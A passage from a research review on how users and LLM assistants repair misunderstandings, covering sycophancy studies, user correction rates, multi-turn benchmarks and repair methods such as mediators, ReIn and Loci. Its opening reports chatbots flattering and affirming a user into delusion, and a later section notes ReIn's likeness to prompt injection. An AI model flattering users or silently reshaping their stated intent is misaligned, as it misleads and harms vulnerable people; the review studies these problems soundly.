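Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers, programs OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect this kind of behaviour. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that he was unique. The classifiers don't measure whether the agreement was mistaken, but at those rates it can hardly have depended on what Brooks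 said. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who answered with generic advice such as how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025 (Michigan Public, 2026).

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's beliefs. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The 12 percent with GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusions, but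 the study had too little data to say whether GPT-5 did better.

All 19 people had come to harm, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The total for sycophancy also includes summaries of what the user had just said, which made up 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages. Such summaries are ordinary grounding by themselves, and Clark and Schaefer counted a paraphrase among the stronger kinds of evidence that a listener has understood. But in these logs the chatbots often rephrased a user's idea and then immediately praised it, which gave the user good evidence that the chatbot had followed the idea but no evidence about whether it was true.

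## What users do when a model misunderstands them

When an assistant has booked the wrong Friday and hasn't noticed, the repair is up to the user. The user has to notice the error, mention it, and get the assistant to act on the correction. Let d be the chance of noticing, w the chance that a user who has noticed says so, and k the chance that the assistant then repairs the error properly. Then:

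share of errors repaired through the user = d × w × k

A user who notices half of the errors, mentions 80 percent of those and gets a proper repair for 60 percent of the errors mentioned will have 24 percent of all errors repaired. The repair rate is determined by how models respond to a complaint, while the rates of noticing and mentioning errors depend largely on the user.

### Do people bother to correct a machine?

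*Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) tested whether people put less effort into repair when they talk to a program. The researchers had 108 adults talk aloud for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot older than today's language models. Half of the participants read Cleverbot's replies on a screen. The other half sat opposite a woman who spoke the replies, which a researcher fed to her through a hidden earpiece. In each group of 54, the researchers told 25 people beforehand that the words came from a chatbot.

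People who faced the woman and did not know about the chatbot started the most repairs, with questions such as "What?" Compared with them, people who read from a screen had 32 percent lower odds of starting a repair after any given reply, and people who knew about the chatbot had 41 percent lower odds. Nearly all users of today's assistants read from a screen and know they are using a program. The estimates imply that participants in that position had about half the odds of starting a repair of those who thought they were talking to a person.

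When Cleverbot asked people to clarify something, they did so about 84 percent of the time. Neither the screen nor the knowledge had a clear effect on how they responded, but Cleverbot made only 210 such requests, too few to rule out a moderate difference. People may therefore be less inclined to start a repair with a machine but still willing to answer its questions, which is another reason for an assistant to ask.

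Cleverbot repaired only 22 percent of the trouble that people pointed out. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) gives transcripts from the same experiment. In one, a participant asked about a strike on the London Underground, Cleverbot replied with something about a celestial being, and the participant said "Fair enough." In every condition, people carried on as if nothing were wrong after more than half of failed repairs. They may have learned that asking Cleverbot was pointless, and people may well make more effort with a modern assistant that responds sensibly. Cleverbot's poor replies wouldn't explain the differences between the groups, though, because all of them talked to the same bot.

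### What people do in real chats

In the chats that Shaikh and colleagues studied, users of language models made repairs far more often than people talking to a human assistant. This is compatible with Corti and Gillespie's result, because people can be less willing to correct a machine and still correct it more often if it misunderstands them more. Some users also start over. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7 percent of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request the user had made in the previous half hour.

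In *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations*, Stevens, Korus-Du and Boden studied repairs in 21 chat transcripts from different kinds of work. They list six things that start a repair: errors, dissatisfactions, shortcomings, apologies, implicit signals and added context. In the train conversation, "That's the wrong Friday" would point out an error, "My brother lands on the 18th" would be an implicit signal, and "I'm working until the 14th" would add context. The user and the model then classify the trouble, specify it and deal with it. Some repairs proceed in small steps, some establish common ground, and some check a result.

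Stevens and colleagues argue that users make repairs for reasons other than system failure. Often nobody can say what the right result is until the user has seen an attempt. Someone who asks for a warmer tone in a letter may not have thought about tone before reading the first draft. A sample of 21 transcripts can show what kinds of repair exist, but not how common they are.

The largest source of frequency data is *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They labeled 249,834 chats on Claude's website from April and May 2026, using an Anthropic tool that doesn't reveal the conversations to researchers. Of these chats, 49.7 percent contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42 percent of the chats with friction, the user had left something out and the model then misread the request, as in the train conversation.

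Users actively tried to deal with the friction in 78.7 percent of the chats that contained it. They made a repair in 49.7 percent of these chats and reworded the request in 22.3 percent. "Repair" is broad here and includes pasting in a text that the model couldn't open. Users restarted in only 0.8 percent, but the study couldn't detect users who opened a new chat.

When users challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to something useful in 81.5 percent of cases, and when they corrected a factual error it did so in 76.8 percent. Rewording the request was less successful, with 19.8 percent of such attempts leading nowhere. These figures don't show that users should challenge the model more often, because a user who can challenge its reasoning probably already knows what is wrong, whereas one who rewords the request may have no idea. The labels are also uncertain. Shao and colleagues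 refined the instructions for each label on ten sample conversations until the labelling model got all ten right, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

Users often don't complain when a model fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found some kind of failure in 63 percent. In 79 percent of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of these users sent only one message and so had no chance to object, but even in longer conversations the figure was 50 percent. Most commonly, the user simply left. Others accepted a confident wrong answer or an answer to a slightly different question.

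Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single messages. The newer models failed much less often, and most of their failures were again invisible. But the study's design nearly guaranteed that most failures would be invisible, because no user replied to the new answers.

A silent user may have noticed the problem and decided not to pursue it. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collects people's chats along with their own accounts of them, quotes a participant who stopped because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Another sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and mentioned only in a separate note that about 10 percent of what the model wrote was inaccurate. In the formula above, these are cases of a low w, while people who accept a confident wrong answer have a low d. A reader often can't tell the two apart from a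 transcript.

These figures suggest roughly how much an assistant should infer from silence. If half of users say nothing during a failed conversation, and nearly all say nothing when things go well, silence at most doubles the odds that all is well. An assistant that was 60 percent sure of the 11th at the start should be no more than 75 percent sure by the end, however many times it has repeated the date. A wrong date may be easier to notice than the average failure, in which case silence would be stronger evidence that the date is right.

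### Is the simulated user too passive?

In sharded conversations, the simulated user supplies one new piece of the task at a time and hardly ever objects to a wrong answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think that this undermines the usual reading of the results, which blames unreliable models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

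1. When a request is incomplete, it is reasonable to guess what a typical user would want and give a provisional answer.
2. The simulated user doesn't correct the wrong assumptions in that answer, but just adds the next fragment.
3. The model takes the fragment as confirmation of its assumptions and builds on them.
4. The conversation therefore fails because the model has misread what the user wants, and not because it can't do the task.
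5. A larger model would fail too, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about what this particular user means.

Provisional answers are sensible when a mistake is easy to fix, but a guess that was reasonable in the first turn can become unreasonable by the fifth. For example, a model may guess the price of a house to give the user an initial estimate of the profit, but there is no reason to keep the guess once the user has stated the price.

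The description of the simulated user is also fair, except that the simulated user did answer clarification questions, so models that asked could get what they needed.

Laban and colleagues expect real users to do worse than their simulated ones, so they think the simulation probably understates the decline. Real people misunderstand terms, lose patience, ask for things that can't be done, and sometimes never supply the last detail. The chat logs lend some support to both this view and its opposite, since many users actively repair problems and many others say nothing or leave. Neither team ran the benchmark's tasks with real users, so it remains unclear whether the simulation overstates or understates the decline.

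In one of Laban and colleagues' additional tests, the simulated user behaved more like an active one. After a sharded conversation, it told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated every piece of the task and asked it to try again. Scores improved but stayed below those for giving the whole task in a single message, so an explicit correction with all the facts does not always restore full performance when it comes at the end. An objection right after the first wrong guess might work better, as might a warning like the "Wait, I forgot to mention" in Tack and colleagues' milder conversations, but this test doesn't show whether either would.

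Models may plausibly mistake silence for approval, because people also tend to take a relevant next turn as a sign of acceptance. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, which would have required otherwise identical conversations in which the user approved, rejected or ignored the guess. Approval may not be necessary for the harm, since the planted answers in Nam and colleagues' experiments misled models even though the user had not accepted them.

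### Understanding the request and carrying it out

Liu and colleagues express their diagnosis as a formula. Let C be the conversation so far, I something the user might want, and R the right response. Then:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The sum covers everything the user might want. P(I | C), called intent inference, is the chance that the model takes the user to want I. P(R | I), called task execution, is the chance that it then produces the right response. Suppose an assistant reads "next Friday" correctly 60 percent of the time and, when it has the right date, books the right train 95 percent of the time. If every booking for the wrong date counts as a failure, the assistant succeeds 57 percent of the time. Perfect booking would raise this to only 60 percent, while always reading the date correctly would raise it to 95 percent.

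The formula assumes that once the model knows what the user wants, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect how well it does the task. Some evidence fits the idea that models struggle mainly with inferring what the user wants. In Tack and colleagues' study, changing the task lowered maths scores more than adding new details did. Changing the task also made a model more likely to lose track of the request, although the two results come from different models.

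Other experiments contradict the assumption. Earlier wrong totals led to new mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' tests, and wrong drafts influenced the solutions in Cheng and colleagues' tests, although the user's intent was clear in both. Errors earlier in a conversation can evidently impair how a model carries out a task, as well as how it infers what the user wants.

If the model's only problem were inferring what the user wants, restating the request clearly would be enough. If the conversation history also impairs execution, the old replies may have to be removed as well. Liu and colleagues' system rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which both clarifies the request and removes the old replies, so its success can't show which of the two mattered.

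### Would a larger model help?

Liu and colleagues argue that scale can't help when users leave information out, because the model has to fall back on what an average user would want, and a larger model only gets better at predicting that. This is convincing for the train conversation. If the user has written only "next Friday", no model, however large, can determine which Friday they mean.

A sharded conversation is different, because the user has supplied every fact by the last turn. Models did nearly as well as usual when they got the same pieces in one message, so the pieces must contain nearly everything needed to identify the task. The model's own replies can't take any of that information away. In the notation of information theory, where H is the average uncertainty that remains about what the user wants:

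H(I | user's messages and model's replies) ≤ H(I | user's messages)

An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the whole conversation as with the user's messages alone. Models do worse with the whole conversation, so the problem must be how they use it, which better training could change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the facts, and their rewriting system recovers the user's request from the same transcript.

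Their other evidence is a reanalysis of the 15 older models in the original benchmark. They report that performance fell by a constant 60 percent or so, whatever the size of the model. That figure appears to be the share of performance the models *kept*. In Laban and colleagues' results, the models kept between 51 and 66 percent of their scores on average, so they lost between 34 and 49 percent. That range is fairly narrow, but the loss is neither constant nor close to 60 percent.

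Liu and colleagues also tested newer models, leaving out captions and summaries and putting the pieces of each task in a natural order. The losses remained large, so an awkward order can't be the main cause. They also varied by model. GPT-5.2 lost nearly half of its average score, while DeepSeek-V3.2, using extended reasoning, lost 36 percent. On Python functions, they lost 53 and 20 percent respectively. If a shared picture of the average user imposed a fixed penalty on every model, the losses should have been more alike. In Chen and colleagues' later replication, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost nothing on the basic Python tasks, so newer models can avoid the loss on at least one kind of task.

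The objection to the benchmark is therefore stronger for real conversations than for the benchmark itself. Real users often do leave out the deciding fact, and the model then has to ask for it or rely on other information about the user.

### When the user cannot see the error

The user in the train conversation can spot the wrong date because they know the right one. Suppose they also ask whether they need a visa for a stopover, and the assistant says no because it assumes they have a French passport. If they don't know that the answer depends on nationality, they have no reason to mention theirs or to question the reply.

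In such a case d is close to zero. If d is 5 percent, and w and k are 80 and 60 percent as before, the assistant will repair only 2.4 percent of such errors. Even if users mentioned every error they noticed and the assistant fixed every error they mentioned, the figure would rise only to 5 percent. Encouraging users to speak up, or training models to take corrections better, would therefore make little difference.

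The people who most need help may also be the least able to repair the conversation. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) cites research showing that users often can't tell how their wording led to a particular reply, and that bad replies disproportionately affect people with less education or weaker English. Users can also be wrong about what a model can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 754 programming chats and found signs of such misconceptions in 450, though this is not a general rate because a model had preselected the chats as likely cases. It also reports that models sometimes supplied an alternative solution without explaining why, which solves the immediate problem but leaves the misconception in place.

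High stakes make users more careful, though perhaps not in the most helpful way. In Shao and colleagues' data, the share of chats in which users mainly reworked the output fell from 60 percent for consequential tasks to 52 percent for those with the highest stakes, while the share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 percent. Shao and colleagues describe this as close scrutiny in one place and as a possible weakening of human oversight in another. Both could be true, since a user who can't judge a legal clause may sensibly ask what it means, but the explanation comes from the same model that may have got the clause wrong.

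Users have some ways of checking a model's answers. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis on WildChat conversations, describes people testing a chatbot's competence by asking questions they can already answer, much as a teacher would. Pütz writes in *Making Sense through Disagreement* that users generally question doubtful output with slightly altered methods from human conversation. However, a correct answer about visa rules in a country the user knows is weak evidence that the model is right about an unfamiliar country, and a user who looked up every rule would have little need for the assistant.

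It seems reasonable for whichever party can check more easily to do the checking. In the visa example, that is at first the assistant, which can write "No, assuming you have a French passport." The user only needs to know their own nationality, not visa law, to correct this. The few extra words raise d from almost zero to nearly one, and the user can then take over the repair.

Stating assumptions would give experts caveats they don't need, and listing every assumption would bury the important ones. An assistant could state only the assumptions that would change the answer and that the user can check, such as nationality in the visa reply.

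If the assistant has the right passport but the wrong rule, stating its assumption won't help, because the user can't tell that the rule is wrong. Abbaschian (2026) argues in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that misunderstandings have the most serious consequences when neither party recognises them, and that this is becoming more likely as AI agents write and interpret messages for people. The same applies when the assistant confidently states a wrong rule and the traveller believes it. The assistant, or the company that provides it, therefore has to do the checking, for instance by looking up the current rule with the country's immigration authority before answering.

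## Rescuing a conversation that has already gone wrong

By the time the user in the train example notices the wrong Friday, the conversation contains one wrong date and plenty of good information, such as the destination, the budget and the wish for a quiet hotel. A rescue should remove the date and keep the rest.

The remedies in this section change the text given to the model before its next reply, without changing the model itself. They differ mainly in how much of the old conversation they keep.

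### Starting again

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone badly to start a new one with the same information if there is time, because a model that has gone wrong seldom recovers. They also advise gathering all the requirements into one message before starting over. The user can ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, then paste the result into the new chat.

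The benchmark supports this advice. On the four tasks with a right or wrong answer, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it received the pieces of an instruction one at a time and 90.9 when it received them all in one list. Users who start again will probably get somewhat less than 90.9, because they usually do so after a failure, and requests that fail once tend to be harder than average.

Starting a new conversation removes the model's wrong interpretation, but the user may repeat the words that caused it. If the model misread "next Friday", for example, the user has to notice that the phrase was the problem and write the date instead.

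### Saying everything again in the same chat

A user who doesn't want to start over can restate the requirements where they are. Laban and colleagues tested two versions of this. One is the recap mentioned earlier, in which the simulated user rejects the model's answers at the end of a sharded conversation and restates the whole task. In the other, called snowball, the user repeats all the earlier pieces each time they add a new one. The scores are averages over the same four tasks:

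| How the model got the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, while repetition recovered 31 percent of it for GPT-4o-mini and 18 percent for GPT-4o. Some of the recap's gain may come from having another attempt, since each conversation is scored on its best attempt. Laban and colleagues call the recap unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. That matters less for a rescue, since a user can recap whenever they notice a problem.

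The recap gives the model the same facts as the single list, but the scores were 18 and 14 points lower. The main difference is that the recap follows the failed conversation. Leaving that conversation in place evidently hurts performance a lot, even when the user has rejected the earlier answers and supplied everything the model needs.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) found much the same in conversations where earlier turns had pressed a model towards a false claim. Telling the model to reset, or taking the claim back, restored normal behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Having the model verify its own answer worked in 3. With the full history, the average gap from normal behaviour was 0.46. Removing the turn with the strongest pressure reduced it only to 0.41, and removing the medium-pressure turns as well reduced it to 0.28. Removing all the misleading turns closed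 the gap, as expected, because it left a clean conversation. Li and colleagues had more success with replacing single replies, but they needed the right answer to find out which replacements worked.

Another approach keeps the whole history but labels the user's messages by importance. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) scores each message by how closely it matches a description of the desired output, with a bonus for messages in the middle of the conversation, which models tend to neglect. It labels messages with above-average scores "CONFIRMED" and the rest "UNCERTAIN". Over three tasks, this raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 53.3 to 68.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 57.3 to 75.3.

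It is less clear whether the relevance scores cause the improvement. On 25 maths problems, the method scored 68.0 with its real relevance scores and 60.8 with random ones, but Setti and colleagues had used the same problems to check how much weight to give each part of the score. The labels are also badly named, because nobody has confirmed anything. In the paper's example, the question the user wants answered is marked "UNCERTAIN". The bigger problem for rescuing a conversation is that the assistant can misunderstand a relevant message. For example, the date of a trip is highly relevant even if the assistant has it wrong.

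### Rewriting the request

Liu and colleagues remove the old replies automatically by putting a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes what the user wants as one complete request in the first person. The assistant works from this request alone.

To guide the mediator, the researchers had another model derive general rules from failed conversations, each paired with a complete instruction that had succeeded on the same task. They used five examples per task and left those examples out of the test. One rule is to take figures and details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

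| Model | Whole task in one message | Several turns | Several turns, with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with extended reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7 as GPT-5.2's score for the whole task, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered roughly 60 percent of the loss for each model, and repeated runs of the same task became more consistent. But the gains were uneven across tasks. Scores on tool calls rose by 40 to 46 points, while scores on database queries stayed 27 to 32 points below their single-message level.

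Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways of condensing the history with GPT-4o-mini. An ordinary summary raised the model's average score from 53.6 to only 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and looks them up later, raised it to 56.5. They conclude that the model needs a clear statement of what to do with the facts, in addition to remembering them.

A plain list of the user's messages may work better than the mediator. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 when Laban and colleagues gave it the pieces as a list, compared with 73.9 on the same kinds of task with the mediator. The comparison is reasonable because the model's other scores in the two studies are within about three points of each other. However, the list used the researchers' original wording, while the mediator had to work from a simulated user's rewordings. A list works only if the messages make sense without the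 model's replies. A mediator can use those replies to work out which option "Book the cheaper one" refers to.

Discarding all the replies also throws away good work. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes designs that try to save it. A reviewer model identifies the task and what the assistant got right. Two of the designs, Reset and Gated Reset, then use a fixed template to pass these on with the user's latest message. In another, Rewrite, a model writes the new text more freely, with instructions to keep every detail the assistant could act on. Saving good work should help with tasks like programming, where Li and colleagues found that models did worse without their earlier drafts.

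*ACR* (2026) describes a lighter form of editing, in which a controller chooses between operations such as filtering out noise and correcting statements that conflict with what the system can currently observe. Correction leaves the rest of the history unchanged. It could fix a wrong assumption about an object's location, but in the train conversation, nothing the system can observe conflicts with 11 December until the user objects.

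### When the rewritten version is wrong

A mediator also has to understand the user. Liu and colleagues hope that it can learn each person's habits, such as saying "next Friday" to mean the Friday of the following week. Their experiments provide little evidence of this, because the simulated users all behaved much the same way, and the rules shown in the paper would suit almost anyone.

Without such knowledge, the mediator can only guess the date, and one of its rules requires it to replace ambiguous terms with precise ones. If it writes "I want a train on Friday 11 December", the guess looks like the user's own statement, and the assistant has no reason to question it.

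In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) describes a closely related problem called trace mutation, in which a model restates something from earlier in the conversation, changes its meaning, and presents the new version as already settled. The user then has to notice the change and reopen the point. Bensen warns that people who take a summary into a new chat may carry these errors over, which would weaken Laban and colleagues' advice to have the model consolidate the requirements.

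This is still mostly a proposal, based on two exchanges from Bensen's own sessions with language models. In one, the user wrote that they would merge their code back into a framework some day but had to get away from it for now, and the model approvingly offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". In the other, the user asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into a methods section, and the model answered that "you" had been.

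Bensen then showed the first exchange to models from ten families in 40 sessions. In 16 of them, the model initially thought something had gone wrong, but it did not identify the reversal of the user's plan in any of them. After hints, it found the relevant passages in all but eight sessions. Models may be bad at spotting such reversals, but they may also have disagreed that there was one, since many reasonably read the line as advice against procrastination. Bensen was the only judge of the answers, changed the questions along the way and tested no remedy.

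This study doesn't show how often a summary carries an error into a new chat. The risk is still plausible, and a user can guard against it by reading the summary before pasting it. For example, someone who wants to leave on the 18th can easily spot the mistake in "A train on Friday 11 December".

### Planting a recovery plan

*ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for companies that don't want to edit their customers' conversations, retrain the model or rewrite carefully tested instructions. At the start of each turn, a separate model checks the conversation against a list of known problems. If it finds one, it inserts a short description of the problem and what to do about it into the assistant's private reasoning. The assistant then continues as though it had written the description itself, and the existing conversation stays unchanged.

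The problems on the list come from the user's side. A request may be ambiguous, for example because it has two possible meanings or because "that one" could refer to several things, or it may ask for something the service can't do. For ambiguous requests, the plan is to file an internal report that describes the ambiguity and lists any actions the assistant has postponed because of it. For unsupported requests, the assistant should explain its limits, suggest alternatives and, if necessary, transfer the user to a human agent with a summary of the conversation.

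Kim and colleagues tested this on 98 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and made 588 cases by introducing different kinds of problem at the start of the conversations. They report that the planted reasoning substantially raised the share of tasks completed and worked better than changing the assistant's instructions. It also helped with contradictory requests and requests outside the service's field, two kinds of problem they had left off the checking model's list.

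These tests cover problems the researchers placed at the beginning of a conversation, so they don't show how well the method works after an assistant has made three bookings based on a misreading. The method also resembles prompt injection, an attack in which someone slips instructions into the text a model reads. Kim and colleagues discuss this similarity, and found that with specially defined recovery tools, the planted reasoning could override the usual ranking of whose instructions the assistant follows. That makes the method more effective, but a company also has to protect the checking model as carefully as the assistant.

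### Removing only the faulty interpretation

The remedies so far keep the whole history, discard it, or have a model rewrite it. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis present Loci, a method that tries to find the particular interpretation that caused the failure.

Loci treats the assistant's understanding as a list of constraints, one for each exchange. Each constraint rules out some of the things the user might want. This list, the assistant's working state, records how the assistant interpreted the user's words, which may differ from the words themselves. In the train conversation, the user wrote "next Friday", but the list contains "Friday 11 December".

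When the user rejects a proposal, Loci has to work out which constraint is to blame. To do so, it goes through all the things the user might have wanted instead. If the user really wanted the 9.14 on the 18th, for example, then the constraint on the date must be wrong. Each possibility gets a weight:

weight of a candidate = the product, over all constraints, of ρ if the candidate fits the constraint and 1 − ρ if it doesn't

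Here ρ is how reliable the assistant's interpretations usually are. (The full version has another factor for how likely each misreading is, which was 1 in most of the experiments.) Dividing each weight by the total gives b(x), the belief that the user wants candidate x. The corruption score of a constraint is the total belief in the candidates that it excludes:

cᵢ = Σ b(x), over all candidates x that constraint i rules out

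Suppose the assistant has recorded three constraints: the train leaves on 11 December, it leaves in the morning, and it is direct. The assistant proposes the only train that fits, and the user says no. With ρ = 0.9, and all the other trains equally likely at the outset, the beliefs are:

| Train | On the 11th? | Morning? | Direct? | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December, 9.14 | yes | yes | yes | rejected | 0% |
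| 18 December, 9.14 | no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 18 December, 10.14 | no | yes | yes | 0.081 | 32% |
| 11 December, 18.20 | yes | no | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 18 December, 9.40 | no | yes | no | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 4% |

The date constraint excludes three of the remaining trains, so it scores 68 percent. The morning constraint scores 32 percent and the direct-train constraint scores 4 percent. The scores add up to more than 100 percent because two constraints exclude the 9.40 on the 18th, so it counts twice.

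Loci then uses the highest-scoring constraint's score to decide how to handle it. If the score is low, Loci keeps the constraint. If the score is in between, it checks with the user. If the score is very high, it removes the constraint without asking, which Morosini and colleagues call masking.

Suppose the limits are 40 and 80 percent. The assistant asks whether the user wants to travel on 11 December, and the user says no. The assistant then removes the date and keeps the other two constraints because their scores are below 40 percent. Two trains now fit, both on the 18th, so the assistant only has to ask which one the user prefers.

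The timetable affects the scores as much as the conversation does. If there were three direct evening trains on the 11th instead of one, the morning constraint would score 59 percent and the date only 41, and Loci would check the time of day first. But anyone reading the conversation would suspect "next Friday" before "in the morning". The method can allow for this because each constraint can have its own reliability. If the date had a ρ of 0.6, it would score 81 percent even with the extra evening trains. But in their experiments, Morosini and colleagues gave all the constraints in a conversation the same reliability.

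### How well Loci works

Most of the experiments use the game 20 Questions, in which the assistant has to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place from a list of 21 to 37 candidates. In the controlled version, the researchers made the assistant misapply some of the answers, so they knew which constraints were wrong.

When each answer had a 50 percent chance of going wrong, the constraint with the highest score was wrong in 74.4 percent of the failed games. The best alternative, called Counting, picked out a wrong constraint in 62.8 percent. It drops one constraint at a time and counts how many candidates become possible. In the train example, the count is two for the date, one for the morning and none for the direct train.

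About half of the constraints in these games were wrong, so choosing one at random succeeded 55 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance of error, Loci and Counting performed almost equally, at 50.9 and 50.0 percent. When the researchers planted exactly one error, Counting did slightly better than Loci, at 73.7 percent to 71.9 percent. Loci is therefore mainly useful when there are several errors at once.

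The researchers also measured how many extra questions, checks and wrong guesses it took to reach the right answer after the first failure. In the free-form games, Llama 3.1 8B made up its own questions and played the user, so the misunderstandings arose naturally. The last column comes from MultiWOZ, a collection of service dialogues, with errors planted in requirements such as a hotel's price or area.

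| Method | Controlled games | Free-form games | Service dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Counting, checking every suspect | 13.5 | 21.0 | 3.3 |
| Loci, checking every suspect | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Loci, removing every suspect | 30.2 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| Loci, choosing whether to keep, check or remove | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

In the free-form games, Loci's average was 46 to 79 percent lower than the best alternative's, depending on the category. Part of the gap is because Loci could remove constraints without asking, which the alternatives could not do. When every method had to check each suspect, Loci's advantage was 35 to 50 percent, which is a fairer measure of how well it finds errors.

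Starting again did very badly in the games because the assistant kept misunderstanding answers at the same rate. In the controlled games, starting again took 16 further turns when 10 percent of answers went wrong and 122 when half did. In the service dialogues, where the user's answers during the repair were always understood, it was better than every alternative except Loci. Only two or three exchanges in these dialogues stated requirements, so starting again discarded little. A train booking is more like these dialogues than like 20 Questions, so someone with three requirements can reasonably start over, as long as they write the date clearly, for example as "18 December".

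Removing every suspect requirement also worked best in the service dialogues, even though this sometimes removed correct ones. When the assistant can recover a lost requirement by asking one question, checking each requirement before removing it is hardly worth the effort.

### Can the model find its own misunderstanding?

Asking the assistant where it went wrong is simpler than using Loci, but it took more turns when Morosini and colleagues tried it in the free-form games. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the questions and answers, the candidates it had kept after each answer, and its rejected guesses, and had it rank its interpretations by how likely they were to be at fault. Checking the interpretations in that order took 21.2 further turns on average. Checking them in Loci's order took 12.5, which is 41.1 percent fewer.

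The model's ranking seems to have been almost useless. In the main free-form experiment, checking the constraints in random order took 21.9 turns, and starting with the most recent took 20.2. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the model's mistakes during the game also caused mistakes in its diagnosis. If the model wrongly classifies penguins as able to fly, it won't flag crossing the penguin off its list as an error. This is a good reason to have something other than the assistant look for the error. But locating mistakes is hard for many models, and the one tested is small and old. The study didn't test whether a stronger or simply different model would do better.

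### What Loci needs in order to work

Loci needs a complete list of the things the user might want. Such a list is realistic for trains and hotel rooms, but not for essays or advice. Morosini and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose candidates as the conversation goes on, but they haven't tested this. Some of the candidates would have to contradict the assistant's current understanding, since only those can reveal a wrong constraint.

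The method also assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout. If the user first wanted the 11th and then changed their mind, no interpretation was wrong, and Loci would search for an error that doesn't exist.

Both language models in the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, are far weaker than current assistants. A stronger model would misinterpret fewer answers, and Loci's advantage over simpler methods is smallest when errors are rare.

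In the experiments, checking a constraint always gave the right result, whereas a real user can reliably confirm a travel date but not whether their passport exempts them from a visa. Loci also starts only after the user rejects something. Many users say nothing when a model fails, and if a user accepts the train on the 11th, Loci never starts.

### Does the user find out what went wrong?

A displayed correction tells the user what was wrong and what has changed. Few of these remedies produce one:

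| Remedy | What it keeps | What it discards | What the user learns about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chat | Whatever the user types again | Everything else | Only what they already knew |
| Recap in the same chat | Everything | Nothing | Only what they already knew |
| Mediator | The user's requirements, in new words | The assistant's replies | Nothing, unless they see the new request |
| ReIn | Everything, with a planted thought added | Nothing | What the service can't do; reports on ambiguous requests stay internal |
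| Loci, when it checks | The constraints that the user confirms | Those the user rejects | Which assumption the assistant doubts |
| Loci, when it removes | The other constraints | The suspect one | Nothing |

Researchers score these methods in ways that favour repairing a misunderstanding without mentioning it to the user. Liu and colleagues count right answers, Kim and colleagues count completed tasks, and Morosini and colleagues count turns. By that last measure, removing a constraint adds no turns, while checking it adds one. In the free-form games, Loci's mixed policy made about seven fewer checks per game than always checking, but added about three questions and wrong guesses. The user answers fewer questions overall, but also hears less about what the assistant had misunderstood.

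This does no harm in a guessing game. In the train conversation, though, Loci might silently remove the date and propose a train on the 18th. The user could accept it and still have a hotel and a table booked for the 11th. Even the question "Do you want to travel on 11 December?" doesn't mention the hotel. To warn the user, the assistant would need a record of which bookings relied on which constraint, and Loci's list doesn't include one.

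With such a record, the assistant could add that the hotel and the restaurant are on the wrong day too. A mediator could do something similar with less work by showing the user its rewrite of their request before the assistant acts on it.

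## Training models to repair in time

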